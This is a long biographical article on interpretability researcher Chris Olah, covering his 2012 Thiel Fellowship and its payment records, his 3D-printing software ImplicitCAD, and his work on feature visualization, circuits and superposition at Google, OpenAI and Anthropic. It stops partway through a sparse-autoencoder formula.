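# Chris Olah's 2012 Thiel Fellowship and his career in interpretability

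## The Thiel Fellowship and Olah's award in 2012

Chris Olah is a Canadian machine-learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and how it produces its outputs. He has no university degree. In June 2012, when he was 19, the Thiel Foundation, the charity of technology investor Peter Thiel, awarded him $100,000 over two years to work on software for 3D printing. About a year into the grant, he switched to neural networks. He later did interpretability research at Google Brain and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. His grant is a useful case for anyone deciding whether to fund interpretability research by people without degrees, because it supported one of the field's best-known researchers while he was finding his way into it.

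A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. A training procedure runs the network on examples and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the answers are good, so engineers do not write the rules the network follows. The resulting list of numbers can sort images or write text, but the people who trained the network cannot tell how it does so just by looking at them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the weights and the activations (the values the units take on a given input) into algorithms a person can follow. On his website, Olah describes his job as "reverse engineering artificial neural networks into human understandable algorithms". Many others now do this work too, including the researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and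 several other places who wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

### The fellowship as it stood in 2012

Thiel co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He announced the fellowship in September 2010 under the name "20 Under 20". He thought that university cost far too much for what it offered and that technological progress had slowed. *The Thiel Foundation*, a Stanford business-school case study (Arrillaga-Andreessen, 2017), reports that he was also intrigued by how much economic value college dropouts had created. The fellowship was one of the foundation's three programmes. The others were Breakout Labs, which gave early funding to science companies, and Imitatio, which supported work on the scholar René Girard's theory that people copy their desires from one another.

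Olah belonged to the second class, which the foundation announced on 12 June 2012. In its press release, Thiel Foundation's *Peter Thiel Announces 2012 Class of “20 Under 20” Thiel Fellows* (2012), it promised each of the twenty fellows $100,000 over two years and mentoring from its network of entrepreneurs, investors and scientists. All of them had been under 20 at the application deadline the previous December. (The Stanford case study gives an age limit of 22, but that rule dates from 2015.)

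Times Higher Education's *Drop out and innovate*, published during the first application round, reported that fellowship recipients would have to leave university, or "stop out" as Thiel preferred to call it, and work full time on their ideas. Popular Science's 2014 article *Why Peter Thiel Pays Students To Drop Out Of School* described the same condition as the programme's one caveat.

The foundation wrote in the release that "nearly a thousand" young people had "now applied", which is more plausibly a running total than the figure for 2012. Marcott reported in *Are Some Entrepreneurial Students Better Off Leaving College?*, an article for MIT's alumni association, that more than 400 people had applied for 24 places in the first round. That would leave somewhat under 600 for the second round, in 2012, which is consistent with the 500 or so a year that Popular Science later reported. On those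 figures, between 3 and 4 per cent of the 2012 applicants got in.

Fellows had a lot of freedom and, in the early years, little help. Newsweek reported in 2017 that they received $4,000 a month and had quarterly check-ins, but had to find their own workspace, mentors and goals. Several people in the first two classes reported problems with depression. Thiel told the magazine that the biggest mistake of the first year was underestimating how much the fellows needed a community. The programme later added group housing, more events and a psychologist. Olah could use little of this because he had no US visa and continued to live in Canada, visiting the San Francisco Bay Area periodically.

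The foundation's three-sentence entry for Olah in the release said he wanted to use 3D printing "to reduce the scope of scarcity", so that anyone with a printer could make teaching aids, basic scientific equipment and useful tools. It said he was already working on a design program, ImplicitCAD. The entry, which Maclean's reprinted in *Two new Thiel Fellows are Canadian*, doesn't mention neural networks. Omar Rizwan, another fellow in the class, planned to speed up progress in artificial intelligence by analysing large sets of internet data.

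### Leaving the University of Toronto

Olah had stopped attending university for unrelated reasons before the foundation chose him. He told the story in a 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. In the introduction, the host, Rob Wiblin, said that Olah dropped out to defend a friend against false terrorism charges, but he wrongly gave the year as 2009.

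The friend was Byron Sonne, a security researcher whom Olah knew slightly through HackLab, a shared technology workshop in Toronto. Police arrested Sonne in June 2010, shortly before the city's G20 summit, after he filmed the security fence. They found chemicals at his house and took them for bomb-making materials. Olah went to the bail hearings during his first year of university, then took his second year off to attend the trial full time. The trial was due to begin on 7 November, according to a post quoted in NOW Toronto's *A new beginning for Byron Sonne*, and Boing Boing's *Trial of Byron Sonne, security researcher jailed for publicizing flaws* appeared on 12 November 2011, so the year off was 2011–12. Olah's age is consistent with this, since he was 19 in June 2012 and so was 17 at most at the end of 2009.

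The court found Sonne not guilty on all charges on a Tuesday, according to *Byron Sonne, accused G20 plotter, not guilty on all charges* in Maclean's. Olah had been typing notes in the courtroom and publishing them online under the username colah, and his *Byron Sonne Trial Notes* dates the verdict to the 15th. Warzecha's *G20 security geek Byron Sonne found not guilty on all charges* places it nearly two years after the arrest. These details fit 15 May 2012, exactly four weeks before the foundation introduced its new fellows.

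Olah had taken up 3D printing during the lulls in the case, and he was already on his year off from university when the fellowship's deadline fell in December 2011. By the time he had the award, that year was nearly over. He told 80,000 Hours that he could go back to university or work on whatever he wanted for two years, and that the choice was not difficult. The grant therefore gave him a reason to stay out of university rather than to leave it.

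### The payment record

Private foundations in the United States must file a public tax return each year, Form 990-PF, which lists their grants. The Thiel Foundation's return for 2014, *Return of Private Foundation* (2015), shows just under $8 million in grants paid that year. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, hosts the accompanying schedule, which itemizes the grants.

The foundation recorded a $100,000 award to Olah, of which it distributed $25,000 in 2014, with nothing still due to him at the end of that year. It listed reports from him on 28 February and 30 June 2014, and judged the grant "in compliance" on the later date.

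The $25,000 looks like half a year of equal monthly payments. Spread over 24 months, $100,000 comes to $4,166.67 a month, and six months of that make $25,000. If the foundation really paid by the month, then the other members of Olah's class should also have received whole multiples of $4,166.67 in 2014, give or take a dollar for rounding. Nineteen of the twenty have a row in the schedule, and seventeen of them pass:

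| Months at $4,166.67 | Amount distributed in 2014 | Fellows from the 2012 class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | $37,500 | 1 |
| 7 | $29,167 | 3 |
| 6 | $25,000 | 5, including Olah |
| 5 | $20,833 | 7 |
| 4 | $16,667 | 1 |
| No whole number | $46,833 and $12,767 | 2 |

Later classes give a better test because the foundation also recorded what it still owed them. Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, won a fellowship in 2014. He received $29,167 that year and was owed another $70,833, which equal seven and seventeen months of payments at about $4,167 a month. Many of the 2013 fellows received $50,000, or twelve months' payments. One fellow received $4,167, which matches the monthly stipend Newsweek reported, rounded to $4,000.

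Olah was probably paid monthly from July 2012 to June 2014, receiving $25,000 in 2012, $50,000 in 2013 and $25,000 in 2014. Dylan Field, a classmate who founded the design-software company Figma, also received $25,000 in 2014, and his grant had a start date of 1 July 2012. But the monthly payments are an inference, because the schedule of grants contains no payment dates. A single cheque for $25,000 in the spring of 2014 would have produced the same entry for that year.

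Olah also appears to have received the other $75,000, which would be reported in the returns for 2012 and 2013, because the foundation owed him nothing more at the end of 2014 and recorded no forfeit. It did record one for Rizwan, who left the programme that year and gave up the rest of his grant.

Whoever prepared the schedule was not very careful, so its details are not fully reliable. Olah's grant is dated 31 December 2012, six months after the announcement, while fourteen of his classmates' grants are dated in May. If his payments had really begun on the last day of 2012, he would have been due $50,000 in 2014. The foundation filed the return with the note "IS THIS CORRECT?" still in another row, next to a sum payable in 2015. That row names a writer who appears elsewhere in the schedule with a grant from Imitatio, so it is probably also a mistake. One fellow's report date is "60/30/14".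 Two people who were not in the 2012 class have grants described as 2012 awards with nothing further due, which suggests that the preparer copied that wording from row to row. The same wording in Olah's row is therefore weak evidence. The amounts are more reliable than the dates and descriptions, since most of them fit one simple rule.

### What the award changed

Olah mainly credits the fellowship with giving his unusual choices third-party validation, which he says makes such choices much easier. He told 80,000 Hours that "adults in my life totally came around once I was given $100,000". They had not been supportive before, and during the Sonne case the adults around him had been deeply worried and had pushed him hard to stay out of it. He agreed that the funding, which people assume is what makes the fellowship valuable, was part of its value, but the adults' change of attitude mattered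 more to him.

Wiblin suggested that the fellowship had stood in for a degree as evidence of ability for employers, funders or visa officers. Olah said there was "an element of that", but added that leaving the usual path frightens people who care about you, and that some sign you are doing something reasonable helps them. In 2012, this second effect reassured people who already knew him and doubted his plan, rather than strangers with a job or visa to give.

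Olah was recalling this nine years later, and the validation is hard to separate from everything that came with it. A letter of praise from the same foundation would hardly have had the same effect, because the $100,000 was part of what made the endorsement convincing. Olah was also telling people at the time that he could do this for two years and still go back to university, which must have made the plan easier to accept. Still, he had little reason to play down the money, and other fellows described a similar effect in business. Newsweek found that the Thiel name almost guaranteed fellows a hearing from investors.

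Thiel told the magazine that the fellowship had to avoid becoming "just another monolithic credentialing system", and gave that as a reason to keep it small. But a good part of the benefit to Olah was that a selective institution had picked him, which is also much of what people get from a famous university.

### Summers's attack and the reply

In October 2013, during Olah's second year as a fellow, the economist Larry Summers attacked the programme at the Nantucket Project, a conference in Massachusetts. Summers had been president of Harvard and US Treasury secretary. He called the fellowship "the single most misdirected bit of philanthropy in this decade" and, in the longer extract printed in Valleywag's *Summers* (2013), described it as a scheme to "bribe people to drop out of college". In remarks also printed in The Harvard Crimson's *Summers* (2013), he said nobody need be sad that Bill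 Gates or Mark Zuckerberg had left Harvard, but they were "extraordinary exceptions", and it would be tragic if any significant number of students of that calibre did the same. He also disliked the signals the programme sent to the rest of society.

Dan Friedman, who had left Yale to join the first class of fellows, replied in TechCrunch the same month. He restated the case for the fellowship and argued that a liberal-arts education was becoming less relevant. Thiel defended the fellowship more modestly in Popular Science the next year. He accepted that college probably offers more to many young people, but said he objected to a "one-size-fits-all society" and wanted "some genuinely different paths".

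The fellowship took only twenty or so people a year, too few to drain the top universities of students, so Summers's objection rests mostly on the signal it sent to others. Students who never applied may have left university because the fellowship made leaving look clever. We can't tell from the fellows' later careers, including Olah's, whether this happened.

The word "bribe" fits some fellows better than others. It fits members of the first class who left good universities with the prospect of the foundation's money. It fits Olah badly because he had already taken his year off, although Summers could fairly have answered that paying someone not to go back is much the same. Fellows could also still finish a degree after taking the money. Eden Full, another of the first fellows, returned to Princeton to finish hers while running the non-profit she had built around her solar-panel device,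 and David Luan went back to Yale after a year. Friedman had counted on being able to return if things went badly. He told Newsweek that the real drawbacks were social, because he would be leaving his close friends behind.

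## From 3D printing to neural networks, 2012 to 2014

Olah was already writing ImplicitCAD, a computer-aided design (CAD) tool for people who like to program, when the Thiel Foundation chose him. The user types a description of an object instead of drawing it with a mouse, and ImplicitCAD turns the description into a file for a 3D printer or laser cutter. Dimensions can be variables, so changing one number can resize a whole part. The usual open-source tool of this kind was OpenSCAD. According to the hardware magazine Hackaday, OpenSCAD users had learned to put up with long rendering times, shapes built from flat polygons, and difficulty making rounded joins. Olah wrote a new geometry engine that handles shapes differently.

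### How ImplicitCAD describes a shape

ImplicitCAD represents a shape as a function that takes a point and returns one number. *Graphics Implicit Definitions*, the Hackage documentation for the first release, calls this number "outwardness". It is negative inside the shape, zero on the boundary and positive outside, so the shape is the set of points where the function is zero or negative.

This makes it easy to combine shapes. A point belongs to the union of two shapes if it lies in at least one of them, which is true exactly when the smaller of the two numbers is zero or negative. The function for the union is therefore the minimum of the two functions, and the function for the overlap is the maximum.

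The first example in Olah's readme for the package, *implicit* (2018), joins a square to a circle centred on one of its corners. With the middle of the square at the origin, the two functions are:

- square of half-width 40: f(x, y) = max(|x| − 40, |y| − 40)
- circle of radius 30 around (40, 40): g(x, y) = √((x − 40)² + (y − 40)²) − 30

At the point (50, 50), f is 10, so the point is outside the square. But g is √200 − 30, or about −15.9, so it is inside the circle. The minimum is −15.9, which puts the point inside the union. (The 10 isn't the true distance to the square, which is about 14.1 because the nearest point is a corner. Only the sign matters here.)

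A plain union leaves a sharp notch wherever the edge of the circle meets the edge of the square, for example at (10, 40). A rounded union fills the notch with a smooth curve, which makes the join look better and usually makes a real part stronger. The user only has to add a radius, such as r = 14. ImplicitCAD then uses a modified minimum, which differs from the ordinary one only where the two numbers are within r of each other. In the source code, *Graphics.Implicit.MathUtil* (2011), Olah explains the matching trick for the maximum: the ordinary function produces a square corner, and he replaces it with a quarter of a circle. For two numbers a and b that are less than r apart, the rounded minimum is

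b + r · sin(π/4 + arcsin((a − b) / (r√2))) − r

When a and b are equal, this is about 0.29r less than the ordinary minimum. The point (9, 41) lies just outside both shapes, where f is 1 and g is about 1.02, so the plain union leaves it out. With r = 14, the rounded minimum there is about −3.1, so the point becomes solid.

ImplicitCAD keeps the description exact until the user exports the model. It then has to approximate the shape with a mesh, like any other program, because 3D printers' software requires one. In December 2012, one user complained that exporting a fairly simple model took a very long time and ran out of memory.

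### The project before and during the grant

Olah was already working on ImplicitCAD unpaid before the foundation backed it. The code repository dates from October 2011, two months before the application deadline, and releases followed in February 2012, August 2012 and January 2013. Olah's copyright notice in the first release is from 2011, although Hackaday puts the project's start in early 2012. On 8 December 2012, he wrote in the discussion thread *Future of ImplicitCAD* that the project had "been around for a bit over a year now".

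The same thread shows that, six months into the grant, ImplicitCAD had a website, outside contributors and at least one serious user, who was designing a 3D printer part with it. Olah listed eleven possible additions, including faster rendering on graphics chips and a solver for geometric constraints. Another contributor, Matthew Sorensen, warned that trying to support everything would leave them with many half-finished features.

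Olah had also found that few people wanted the program in its original form. It was a library for Haskell, a programming language with a reputation for being difficult, and when he showed it at Maker Faire in New York the reaction "ranged from unenthusiastic to negative". Several visitors told him, unprompted, that it should read OpenSCAD files. He said "people were terrified of Haskell", so he added an extended version of OpenSCAD's language.

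Nothing in the thread suggests that he was about to leave. After he left, development stalled until Julia Longtin took over as maintainer. She used the program to teach 3D printing, and Longtin's *ImplicitCAD* (2023) was released more than a decade after the grant began. The fellowship's original project therefore produced a small, lasting piece of free software, but it did little to reduce scarcity, the aim stated in the foundation's announcement.

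Olah later came to think that the aim rested on a mistake. He told 80,000 Hours that the hope was for a printer that could print most of its own parts and so spread cheaply. Enthusiasts called the parts it couldn't print "vitamins", but these were the hard parts, so printing 80 per cent of a printer was much less progress than it sounded. He also no longer believes that a lack of open-source design software was what held 3D printing back.

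### Why he changed subject

Olah moved to neural networks after about a year, and he gives several reasons. His main collaborator on the 3D-printing work had dropped out. Neural networks had also just become exciting, because in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues at the University of Toronto, which Olah had left, built one that beat all its rivals in a major image-recognition contest. And Michael Nielsen, whom Olah knew in Toronto, was running a seminar on the subject.

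A dinner in 2012 or 2013 played a smaller part. Olah ate with his friend Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities. Amodei was then a graduate student and had met Karnofsky through giving a large share of his stipend to GiveWell. Olah pitched his plan to bring 3D printers to everyone and perhaps end scarcity. Karnofsky told him that he didn't think the plan was valuable, but that it seemed a great way to develop skills.

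Olah was "very miffed" and took a few years to come round, but he now thinks it was useful to hear. Karnofsky didn't mention machine learning as an alternative, and Olah says he was getting excited about it separately. Neural networks attracted him because they could do things no human knew how to program, and nobody knew what was going on inside them, a question that he told 80,000 Hours "just really hooked" him.

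Olah gave this account in 2021, and people tend to make a career change sound tidier than it was. His account is still believable, partly because several of the reasons he gives are unflattering or accidental.

The grant made the change easy because Olah had about a year of support left and could spend it on something other than ImplicitCAD. If a funder had paid him specifically to finish that project, he would have had to continue with work he was losing faith in or apply for new money in a field where he had no record. The foundation kept paying, and still considered his grant in compliance about a year after he switched. But it had picked him for 3D printing, so it can't take credit for spotting a talent for neural-network research.

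### Working with Michael Nielsen

Nielsen, Olah's mentor, had co-written the standard textbook on quantum computing and held senior research posts, but in 2008 he gave up a tenured position to campaign for open science. By the time Olah joined his seminar, Nielsen was writing a free online book, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. In its *Acknowledgements*, he describes the seminar as an online study group, names Olah as one of its seven participants, and thanks him for continuing to share "his rapidly expanding knowledge of neural networks".

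Olah told 80,000 Hours that Nielsen treated him much "like one of his grad students" for six months to a year, and that this helped him mature a great deal as a researcher. The arrangement gave him something like the start of a doctorate under an experienced scientist, but outside a university. He already knew Nielsen, who supervised him while the fellowship paid for his time.

The help went both ways. One chapter of the book, *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, explains a theorem that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like. Nielsen credits Olah with suggesting that he prove it by building a lookup table. The idea is as follows:

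1. Give a unit a very large weight. Its output is then close to 0 for inputs below some threshold and close to 1 above it, like a step.
2. Take two such units with different thresholds, and add the first one's output multiplied by h to the second one's multiplied by −h. The result is a bump of height h between the two thresholds, and zero elsewhere.
3. Divide the range of inputs into many short intervals, give each one its own pair of units, and set each h to the value the function should have there.

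The approximation improves as the number of intervals increases. The network works only as a lookup table, so the proof is easy to follow but doesn't show how trained networks work. The network also uses a great many units side by side.

Nielsen has since taken the book down. In the note that replaced it, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2026), he wrote that he no longer wants to help train people to work on frontier AI, and called taking a job at a leading lab "one of the worst life choices". Anthropic, which Olah co-founded, is one of the labs Nielsen criticizes most.

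### "Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology"

On 6 April 2014, with about three months of the grant left, Olah published *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* on his blog. The essay is about what happens when a network's layers have very few units. He chose tiny networks because a layer with two units can be drawn. Each unit's output is one coordinate, so every layer produces a new two-dimensional picture of the data. Readers can then watch the network move the points until its last step, which always draws a straight line between the two classes.

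In his main example, one class of points in the plane fills a disc of radius 1/3, and the other fills a ring around it, between radius 2/3 and radius 1. He claims that no network, however deep, can classify these points perfectly without a layer of at least three units.

Each layer in his proof multiplies the point by a table of weights W, shifts it by a fixed amount b, and then applies tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, to each coordinate.

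If W can be inverted, so can the whole layer. The layer can stretch and bend the plane, but it can't tear or fold it. Mathematicians call such a map a homeomorphism, and topology is the study of what these maps leave unchanged. The ring still surrounds the disc after the layer is applied, even if both are distorted. No straight line can separate them, because if the whole ring is on one side of a line, everything it encloses is on that side too.

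If W can't be inverted, the layer squashes the plane onto a line or a single point. Any line through the disc also crosses the ring, so some points of A land on the same spot as some points of B, and no later layer can separate them. A layer with only one unit has the same problem. Adding more layers repeats these two cases, so depth doesn't help.

Olah trained a two-unit network on the problem anyway. It got about 80 per cent of the points right and then stuck.

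With a third unit, the network can move the data into three dimensions, where the ring no longer encloses the disc. Olah shows a picture of what a network learned, but a solution is also easy to build by hand. An equilateral triangle whose sides just touch the disc has corners twice as far from the centre as its sides, so the corners reach exactly to the inner edge of the ring. Each of the three units can give about −1 on the inner side of a different edge of the triangle and about +1 beyond it. The three outputs then add up to about −2 or less for every point in the disc. Every point in the ring is beyond at least one edge or at a corner, so its total is about −1 or more. The plane where the total is −1.5 therefore separates the classes.

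The proof is sound but covers a narrow case. It does not apply to ReLU, a now very common alternative to tanh that sets all negative numbers to zero and so can't be inverted. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, cite Olah's essay as an early intuition and prove a result for a related problem that does cover ReLU. They show that when two classes are linked like rings in a chain, a plain network no wider than the space they sit in can't separate them at any depth, with ReLU or any other function that never changes direction. They also show that several features of modern networks avoid this limit without extra width, because they let the network fold space.

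It is less clear whether this matters in practice. Olah admitted that wider networks could handle his examples quite easily, and that images of dogs are unlikely to be completely surrounded by images of cats. He thought more complicated tangles might occur in real data. Even then, a network could stretch the tangled part very thin and get nearly everything right. He had only an intuition that this would be a dead end.

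Olah opens the essay by complaining that it is hard to understand what a neural network is really doing, so his interest in that question was public by April 2014. His approach differed from his later work, though. He studied how the data changes shape from layer to layer, and didn't try to read an algorithm from the weights. He also doesn't mention safety. Much of the essay is about making networks work better. In one experiment, he replaced the last step of some digit-recognition networks with a comparison to the nearest known examples, which cut their 1 per cent error rate by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. When he trained networks for this kind of comparison from the start, their error rate was 4 to 5 per cent.

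In a comment on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), Olah wrote that he had "tried really hard" to use topology to understand neural networks, but hadn't made much progress after a decade.

His way of working carried over more directly from ImplicitCAD. He posted the essay as "an experiment in doing research openly", asked readers to send corrections through GitHub, where he kept ImplicitCAD's code, and admitted that he knew very little about knot theory. He thanked Nielsen, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural-network researcher in Montreal, among others, for their comments. Less than two years earlier, he had been known mainly for 3D-printing software. He became an intern at Google within months of posting the essay.

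## Google Brain, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2014 to 2026

After his apprenticeship with Nielsen, Olah began emailing laboratories to ask if he could visit. He wrote these emails carefully, and spent about a week on the one to Yoshua Bengio, who had put out a call for PhD students. Bengio accepted him even though he had no undergraduate degree, but Olah decided not to go.

He also gave talks to research groups about his own results, which he described to 80,000 Hours as "very modestly interesting". After one at Google, Jeff Dean, a co-founder of the company's deep-learning group, Google Brain, offered him an internship. The group had about 30 people at the time. Nothing in Olah's account suggests that Bengio or Dean cared about the Thiel Fellowship. Both, as researchers, could judge his work for themselves, and Olah says it helped that the field was small and growing quickly.

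He was still an unusual hire. *Quick facts on the Google Brain AMA* (2016), a blogger's tally of Google Brain staff backgrounds after a public question-and-answer session, found that 78 per cent had doctorates and 95 per cent had bachelor's degrees. It called Olah "a clear outlier". Even the other interns were PhD students, several years older than he was. Later, when he tried to make friends with PhD students, some called him "Dr. Olah" and asked to be his intern.

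### How long he was at Google

Olah says his internship "went on and on and on" for two years. Accounts of his whole time at Google range from three to six years. Wiblin said four, and Olah said "five-ish" and then "maybe six". *Who is Chris Olah?*, a Fortune profile (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), gives three, starting in 2015.

Documents from the time support an estimate that Olah spent about four years at Google. Google's blog listed him as an intern in June 2015. That September, while answering questions on Reddit with Corrado, he said he had already done three internships with the main deep-learning team. Three would be hard to fit into the first nine months of 2015, so he probably started in 2014, the year given in IQ.wiki's *Chris Olah*. The "two-year internship" was apparently several internships in a row, and would have ended in 2016, when he moved to a full-time research post at 23. He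 was still a Google research scientist on 12 March 2018, when the company published his *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks*, and he joined OpenAI later that year.

### The visa

Olah also needed a visa to work in the United States. He told 80,000 Hours that almost all US work visas require an undergraduate degree, and that he was on a "really weird" one for aliens of extraordinary ability, the O-1. Illinois Tech (2026) confirms that the O-1 has no degree requirement, but applicants have to meet at least three other criteria. According to Stony Brook University's *O-1 Status*, the accepted evidence includes press coverage of the applicant's work, judging other people's work, original contributions of major significance, a critical role at a distinguished organization, and high pay.

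All of these depend on what a person has already done, so the O-1 suits a researcher with a few years of visible work much better than a 19-year-old with a plan. The holder may also work only for one employer, in the job described in the approved petition. The first approval lasts up to three years, and extensions come a year at a time.

### DeepDream and feature visualization

At Google, Olah made a minor contribution to TensorFlow, the company's machine-learning software, among other work. Mostly he tried to find out what was going on inside neural networks, and many of his early attempts failed. Then he heard a talk by a colleague, Alexander Mordvintsev, who had found a way to make a network produce strange, dreamlike pictures. Olah dropped all his other projects to work on the technique.

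When engineers train an image network, they hold the images fixed and adjust the weights. Mordvintsev's method holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Suppose a is the activation of some unit and x is the list of pixel values. The computer works out the gradient of a with respect to x, which gives, for every pixel, how much a would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises a:

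new x = x + (step size) × (gradient of a at x)

Repeating this many times is called gradient ascent. For the simplest unit, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, the gradient is the list of weights, so the image gradually turns into the pattern the unit matches. Units deep in a network have no fixed pattern, so the computer has to recalculate the gradient at each step.

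If the unit stands for a category such as "banana", the process can start from random noise and end with something like a banana. But *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the post that introduced the work, reported that this doesn't work very well unless the image is also pushed towards the statistics of natural photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

Olah and his colleagues made the pictures that became famous as DeepDream by starting from a photograph and amplifying the activations of a whole layer. One way to do this is to change the image to increase the sum of the squares of those activations. The derivative of a² is 2a, so the units that are already most active have the most influence on the change. If part of a cloud slightly activates the units for birds, the first step makes it a little more birdlike, which activates those units more, and after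 enough steps a bird appears in the sky.

Olah's contribution was the pictures of single categories. The barbells he generated (the post calls them dumbbells) had muscular arms attached. The network had learned only from example photographs, and Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that it might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. In the Reddit session, Olah added that his balance beams had legs sprouting from the top and his lemons had knives cutting through them. These pictures showed mistakes that an accuracy score could easily miss, since a network that relies on the arm will still classify most photographs of weightlifters correctly.

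The public excitement lasted a month or two and didn't help the research much. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the team hadn't yet understood what it had found. He compared DeepDream to noticing, before anyone has made a microscope, that a distorted piece of glass can enlarge things. The improved version, feature visualization, produces much clearer pictures of what a chosen part of a network responds to. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) traced it directly to the DeepDream work. Researchers later extended it from single neurons to combinations of neurons. One example is the "activation atlases" that Google and OpenAI published together, announced in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019).

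### Distill, and why he left Google

Olah and his colleagues published much of this work in Distill, an online journal he co-founded for unusually clear explanations of machine learning, often with interactive diagrams. Olah and Satyanarayan mention an article it published in 2017, although Wiblin dated its founding to 2018.

The idea behind it was that science builds up "research debt". Programmers use "technical debt" for the mess that accumulates when they write code quickly and don't tidy it. Olah thinks that poor explanations, bad notation and half-digested ideas accumulate in a field in the same way, so newcomers take longer to learn enough to contribute. He attributes much of that difficulty to a lack of good explanations rather than to the depth of the subject.

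Distill also suited his skills. He says that for a while he may have been the best person in the world at combining illustration with knowledge of machine learning, though he wasn't exceptional in either. His blog posts typically took him 50 to 200 hours each. To his surprise, one university encouraged him to apply for a professorship. Distill's editors stopped publishing the journal in 2021.

After a few years at Google, Olah had a clear and, in his words, "very idiosyncratic" idea of how to do interpretability research. He wanted to build a group around it and share results publicly as they came in, which he calls open-notebook science. He discussed this with Dean and his manager. Both were supportive, and all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. Only Olah has described these talks publicly, so they may have been less harmonious than he remembers. In 2018, with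 several years of published work for an employer to judge, he moved to OpenAI and founded an interpretability group there, the Clarity team.

### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Feature visualization helps to show what a neuron responds to, but not how the network computes the response, which the Clarity team wanted to explain. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), their introduction to the project, proposed that networks are made of features, which are properties of the input that the network detects, and that the weights connect these features into circuits. It also proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The paper called all these claims speculative and said that other researchers were deeply sceptical, since some evidence suggested that image networks mainly respond to texture.

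Their main test case was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image network built at Google. Each neuron seemed to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in a particular orientation. The team chose curves partly because most researchers already accepted that networks detect edges, and curves are only slightly more complex. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could test the neurons on artificial images. The neurons fired for curves in the expected orientation but not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated an image that excited one neuron, it gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire.

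The circuit behind one of these neurons works roughly like this. Take a neuron that detects arches, curves shaped like ∩.

1. An earlier layer contains simpler detectors for short pieces of curve and line. The network applies each of them at every position in the image, which gives a map of where it fires.
2. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each earlier map to the arch neuron. A positive weight means that a short curve found at that position excites the arch neuron, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.
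3. In the grid for short curves that bend the same way as the arch, the large positive weights themselves lie in the shape of an arch. The neuron therefore adds up evidence for a curve at each point where an arch should be.
4. In the grid for short curves that bend the opposite way, the weights along the arch are negative, so a ∪ in the same place lowers the total.
5. If the total is negative, the network replaces it with zero. Otherwise the neuron passes it on to later layers, which use it to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

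The neurons for other orientations have much the same weights, rotated to the matching angle, so a researcher who understands one neuron in the family largely understands the rest.

Because it is easy to see patterns in a table of numbers, the team also tested the explanation by building a network from it. Olah set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm above, without copying the trained weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that its neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations. This is strong evidence that the explanation covers most of what the trained neurons do. It is incomplete because the trained circuit also has many small weights whose purpose the team didn't understand, and its neurons could still respond to something else on rare occasions.

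Nick Cammarata, the first author of *Curve Circuits* and second author of *Zoom In*, was almost certainly a Thiel Fellow too. IEEE Spectrum's *A Fellowship to Start Businesses, Not College* lists a programmer of that name in the first class, in 2011, who was building a tool for teachers' online lessons. me.sh's *Nick Cammarata* attributes the fellowship, work in educational technology and the OpenAI research to the same person. According to the contributions note in *Curve Circuits*, Olah reached an initial understanding of how the network builds its curve neurons, and Cammarata worked out the details. Both had taken the fellowship for other purposes, and they did much of the work on one of the field's best-known early results.

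Two large obstacles made it hard to go further. The first was size. In 2021 Olah said in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. The second was that many neurons respond to more than one thing. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships, so a researcher can't interpret it as any one of them.

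### Anthropic and the problem of superposition

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 with several colleagues, including Dario Amodei, a friend from his fellowship years. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they left over concerns about AI safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021. As a co-founder, Olah had a say in what the company researched, and he has led its interpretability work since. The company made language models, so his team switched from studying image models to studying language models.

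The cat-and-car neuron was an example of what *Zoom In* had called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading features across neurons. This is possible if a feature corresponds to a particular mix of neuron activations, called a direction, instead of a single neuron.

Two neurons, for example, can hold three features. If the two activations are the axes of a plane, each feature can be an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. Reading off a feature means measuring how far the current activations point along its arrow and counting anything negative as zero. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each present feature appears at half strength. The scheme works well as long as features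 seldom occur together, and most features a language model has to represent are absent from most sentences. But each neuron takes part in more than one feature, so looking at either one alone would be misleading.

The team's response was dictionary learning. They train a second, much wider network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list of directions. For an activation vector h, it chooses strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and directions d₁, d₂ and so on, to make this total as small as possible:

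‖h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

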